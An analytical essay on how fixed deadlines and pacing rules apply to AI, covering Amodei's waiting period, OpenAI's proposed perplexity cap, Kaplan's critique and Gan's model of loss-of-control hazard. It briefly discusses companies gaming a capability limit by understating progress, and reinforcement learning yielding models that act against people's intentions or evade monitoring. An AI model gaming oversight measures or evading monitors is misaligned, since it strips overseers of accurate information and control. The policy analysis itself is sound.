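Most evidence about symbolic deadlines comes from machines that engineers launched or switched on for the first time on a particular day. AI systems differ from those machines in several ways, some of which make a fixed date less dangerous. A lesson carries over only if what made the date harmful in the earlier case is also present in AI.

### What AI shares with rockets and reactors

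Before Soyuz 1, Soviet engineers knew that a successful test meant an uncrewed ship completing its flight and landing intact. Developers of general-purpose AI have no agreed equivalent. They rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), says that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Test questions have also leaked into training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory.

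A deadline has more influence when nobody can measure readiness. General Kamanin let Soyuz 1 go ahead after three failed tests because he thought his grounds for objecting were too weak. An official who doubts that a chatbot is ready will often have less evidence than Kamanin had.

Officials also gain from visible use of AI, much as Soviet leaders gained from launches. A district that announces 70 "digital employees" gets credit immediately. Its mistakes are harder to see than those of the builders in Chelyabinsk, where tenants could see that the roof was missing, because someone whose application a model handled badly may never learn that a model was involved.

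Harm may therefore appear late. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error in one case out of 10,000. A trial of 1,000 cases has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing one, but a country that uses the system for five million cases a year can expect 500 errors. This is a reason to expect delayed harm, but it doesn't show that any has happened. The doctors who criticised the DeepSeek rush reported no injuries to patients, which could mean that there were none or that nobody had looked.

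### Where AI differs

Nobody could repair Komarov's parachute once he had taken off, whereas a ministry can switch off a faulty chatbot in an afternoon if its staff still know how to work without it. The value of this advantage depends on how quickly someone notices the fault. An error that harms ten people a day will have harmed 70 after a week and 3,650 after a year. Some of the Pentagon offices that auditors questioned did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems.

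A repair can introduce new faults, so engineers need time to test it, and a close deadline leaves little. Some software cannot be withdrawn after release. Anyone could download DeepSeek's R1, so the company cannot recall copies already running on other people's computers.

Adoption usually spreads through many small decisions, which should make it safer than a single launch because the first hospital to find a problem can warn the rest. This protection is much weaker if they all use the same model. Suppose 300 hospitals each choose a different system, and each system has a 1 percent chance of a serious hidden fault. About three hospitals will have trouble. If all 300 use one model with the same 1 percent chance, there is a 99 percent chance of no trouble and a 1 percent chance that every hospital fails at once. The average number of failures is three in both cases, but a failure everywhere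 does more harm because patients cannot go to another hospital. An adoption target could make a shared model more likely, since agencies in a hurry will tend to buy what their neighbours already have.

Governments chose the dates for Soyuz and the American test reactors, but private companies decide when to release most AI models. A national target therefore mainly affects when agencies and firms install existing models. Companies face their own pressures, though they can sometimes move a date more easily than a president can. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay "very substantial", and more than 100 staff moved to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

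### Ordinary use, weapons and capabilities

A target for using AI in ordinary office work is more likely to produce misleading adoption figures than an accident. An agency can install a model that nobody opens, or a statistical office can raise the reported figure by changing its survey question. Both are easier than changing how people work, and neither puts anyone in much danger. The same target is more dangerous when it covers prescriptions, welfare payments or policing, because a wrong answer can hurt someone before a person checks it. Governments could keep adoption targets for routine paperwork and leave these more dangerous uses out of the count.

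A deadline for fielding an AI weapon is more like Bush's missile defence deadline. The weapon may go unused for years, so routine use will not reveal its faults, and secrecy limits how many outsiders can look for them. The Chinese army's 2027 goal and the Pentagon's project deadlines therefore deserve more concern than Canada's 60 percent target.

It is also harder to set a date for reaching a level of AI capability than it was for a Moon landing. When Kennedy promised the landing, a NASA group had already concluded that it needed no new invention. Forecasts for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people, vary widely. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates are probably too late, given how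 much AI has advanced since then, but the 69-year gap shows how much a forecast depends on the definition. A government that promised such a system by a certain year could keep its promise by choosing an easy definition, but if it chose a hard one, it would be setting a deadline for work that nobody knows how to schedule.

### Amodei's waiting period

Several proposals from late 2026 would make AI development wait for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines American legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower frontier development. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

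The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a stronger successor, which then helps build the next one faster. Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. His own company, Anthropic, adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), which interpreted the shorter period as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

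Unlike a deadline, a waiting period sets the earliest permitted date rather than the latest, so it cannot push anyone to finish early. It also delays research by less than its full length, since a company can keep using its previous model while it waits. If the new model would make research 25 percent faster, the old model does in 14 days what the new one would have done in 11.2, so the company loses 2.8 days. With a 90-day wait, it would lose 18 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the losses would be 7 and 45 days, so a waiting period slows development most when the jump in capability is largest.

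The rule's weakness is that the wait ends after ninety days whether or not anyone has found the model safe. Ninety days is a round number, like the Pentagon's six months. The wait would be useful if outside evaluators examined the model during that time and could extend the deadline, but the wait alone only gives them time to examine it.

### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI proposed a rule that would depend on results. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing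 Too Fast*).

The company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had already proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that capability be measured by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Under the proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

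Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of a limit but doubted that it should be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage, in which a model learns from rewards for solving problems. A Chinese news report on his reply, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives four OpenAI models' scores on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit based on perplexity would have stopped the less capable model first.

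Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company could adjust its training to make the perplexity figure look worse without weakening the model, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives a probability of zero to any text that contains one, which makes its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but could miss a subtler one. An AI company would have to understate its progress to stay within a limit, whereas Soviet managers exaggerated their output to meet a target.

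Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections show that perplexity is a poor limit on its own, but limiting it could still slow development. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, a strict limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially once a limit gives companies more reason to improve models by other means.

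Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project support the limit if a reasonable third party enforces it. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it at least involves a definite number.

The safety milestone may be the hardest part of OpenAI's proposal, since perplexity measures how capable a model is, not whether people can control it. A limit that rises when companies say they are more confident would be a weak safeguard. Someone has to define the required monitoring ability before the companies reach the limit, and someone other than the companies should judge whether they have it.

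### Who does the measuring

Karpf (2026) raised this problem in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, after Amodei's first essay on the subject. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, especially under a plan from the leading company. China's Railway Ministry had a similar conflict of interest when it approved its own signals. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, assess its models and safety practices. These assessments are a useful start, though METR cannot stop a release by publishing a critical report.

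Sarma and colleagues want governments to pay for permanent testing outside the leading companies, with new questions every month and some tests the companies never see. They also recommend that governments revise their plans in response to observable events, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Kaplan likewise wants to track how much AI speeds up AI research, along with each finished model's overall capability and ability to evade monitoring. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives similar weight to AI's share of the work and to progress in monitoring.

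Such triggers suit AI better than dates because forecasts of its progress have been unreliable. But AI companies hold most of the information about their own research, and RAND's researchers expect them to be reluctant to share it with competitors and regulators. An outside body would therefore need a legal right to the data.

### A cap on risk and a cap on delay

A government may want to promise both that AI development will stay safe and that it will not take too long. Gan models when a regulator can keep both promises. His scenario starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually everything. The regulator allows 30 months for this, which would take 18 months at full speed.

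The regulator also caps the hazard, the monthly rate at which people might irreversibly lose control of AI. The cap for three companies together is 0.0492 a month, or slightly less than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each month. Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap, and a catastrophe would arrive after about 11 days on average.

Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reduce it by a factor of roughly 57. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months if the companies use all their computing power for safety. With unrounded figures, the work takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months.

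But if safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the same work would take 34.4 months and the regulator would have to break one of its promises. It might keep both if research were at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or about 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes.

Reaching 0.57 does not guarantee success, because the calculation uses all the computing power for safety and leaves none for building better models. Gan therefore describes a plan the companies could follow, in which they work only on safety for the first 12 months, then develop their models on the original schedule, a year late. Computing power doubles every six months, so after a year they need only an eighth of it for research that would once have taken half, and they use the rest for safety.

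This plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan cannot tell whether any plan would work. The plan is hard to imagine in practice, because customers would get no AI services from these companies for 30 months. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, the companies could follow a milder version, starting with 7.5 months of safety work and serving customers from then on.

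The 30-month limit represents a rival's progress. A symbolic deadline would tighten the same constraint without that justification. If a president wanted development to finish six months sooner, in time for a national celebration, safety research would have to be at least 0.72 times as productive as assumed (17.2 ÷ 24), and the only benefit would be symbolic.

The figures in this scenario, including the 75 percent risk, are judgments, mostly from the AI Futures Project. Gan also cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent. A lower risk would not change the 0.57, because he would lower the cap in proportion. But the assumed productivity of safety research comes from the same group's guess that strict outside assessment could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, so the 0.57 is a fraction of a guessed value. Gan also assumes that companies obey the rules and that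 assessors can measure the hazard, which nobody can do yet.

The reasoning is useful, though the numbers should not guide policy. A regulator that sets both a safety standard and a final date is betting that safety research will succeed in time. It should say in advance whether it will relax the standard or postpone the date if the research does not.

### Target ranges and second reviews

Governments that want to keep a public date could announce a range. Suppose a team thinks it has a 50 percent chance of being ready by June and a 90 percent chance by December. If the minister promises "between June and December" instead of June, the programme's chance of being publicly late falls from 50 percent to 10 percent. The minister may still press for June, so the team should publish its estimates along with the range.

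A range also works for adoption targets. An official who reports 58 percent against a target of 60 has missed it and may be tempted to inflate the figure. With a target range of 50 to 65 percent, the same official has no shortfall to hide. An official at 49 percent would still face that temptation, so the bottom of the range should be a level that the government is nearly certain to reach.

When officials approve a system shortly before a deadline, a different team could review it afterwards, as in the "holding tank" that Cohen and colleagues proposed for drugs. This remedy suits software well, because software can log its answers and managers can suspend it. The Pentagon could do the same for tests that its Barrier Removal Board waives. Each waiver could expire after 90 days unless someone had run the missing test.

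Without an automatic expiry, the second team might not dare to reverse a decision a leader celebrated. A later review also can't replace testing a weapon or a very capable model beforehand, because the first failure could do the worst damage.

### Gates that never open

People who favour deadlines can reply that a safety gate without a deadline invites endless delay. Reviewers get blamed for accidents but seldom for benefits that arrive late, so they can always ask for one more test. This is easier to do with AI because nobody has agreed which tests would be enough. The senators who defended Apollo's deadline also feared endless delay.

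Gan's scenario gives this worry some support. If he keeps the cap on risk but removes the deadline, development is 25 months late when safety research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months late when it is a quarter as productive. A rival that needed only a year to catch up would overtake the cautious country well before then. Slowing down can also increase the risk. In one case where safety research achieves nothing, a rule limiting the computing power for improving models raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living with each dangerous model.

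Delay can also lead to a rush later. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies under a perplexity limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them. Once the limit rose, or a company broke it, those methods could produce very fast progress, and a rival might steal them in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, since the later rush would make it harmful only if the damage outweighed the benefit of the time gained. Raising the limit in small steps would reduce the danger.

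The objection is a good reason to set a deadline for the reviewer's decision, but not for the launch. The reviewer would have to approve the system, refuse it or list the missing evidence by a published date. If the reviewer did none of these, the system would stay out of use. The dispute over American drug reviewers' deadlines suggests that this would not remove all the pressure. But the reviewer could refuse the system without missing the deadline, which is impossible when the deadline is for the launch.

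Anthropic's plan for its next model already works partly this way, since Amodei has said the company will extend the delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The plan would be more convincing if Anthropic published its criteria before January and let METR judge whether they had been met.
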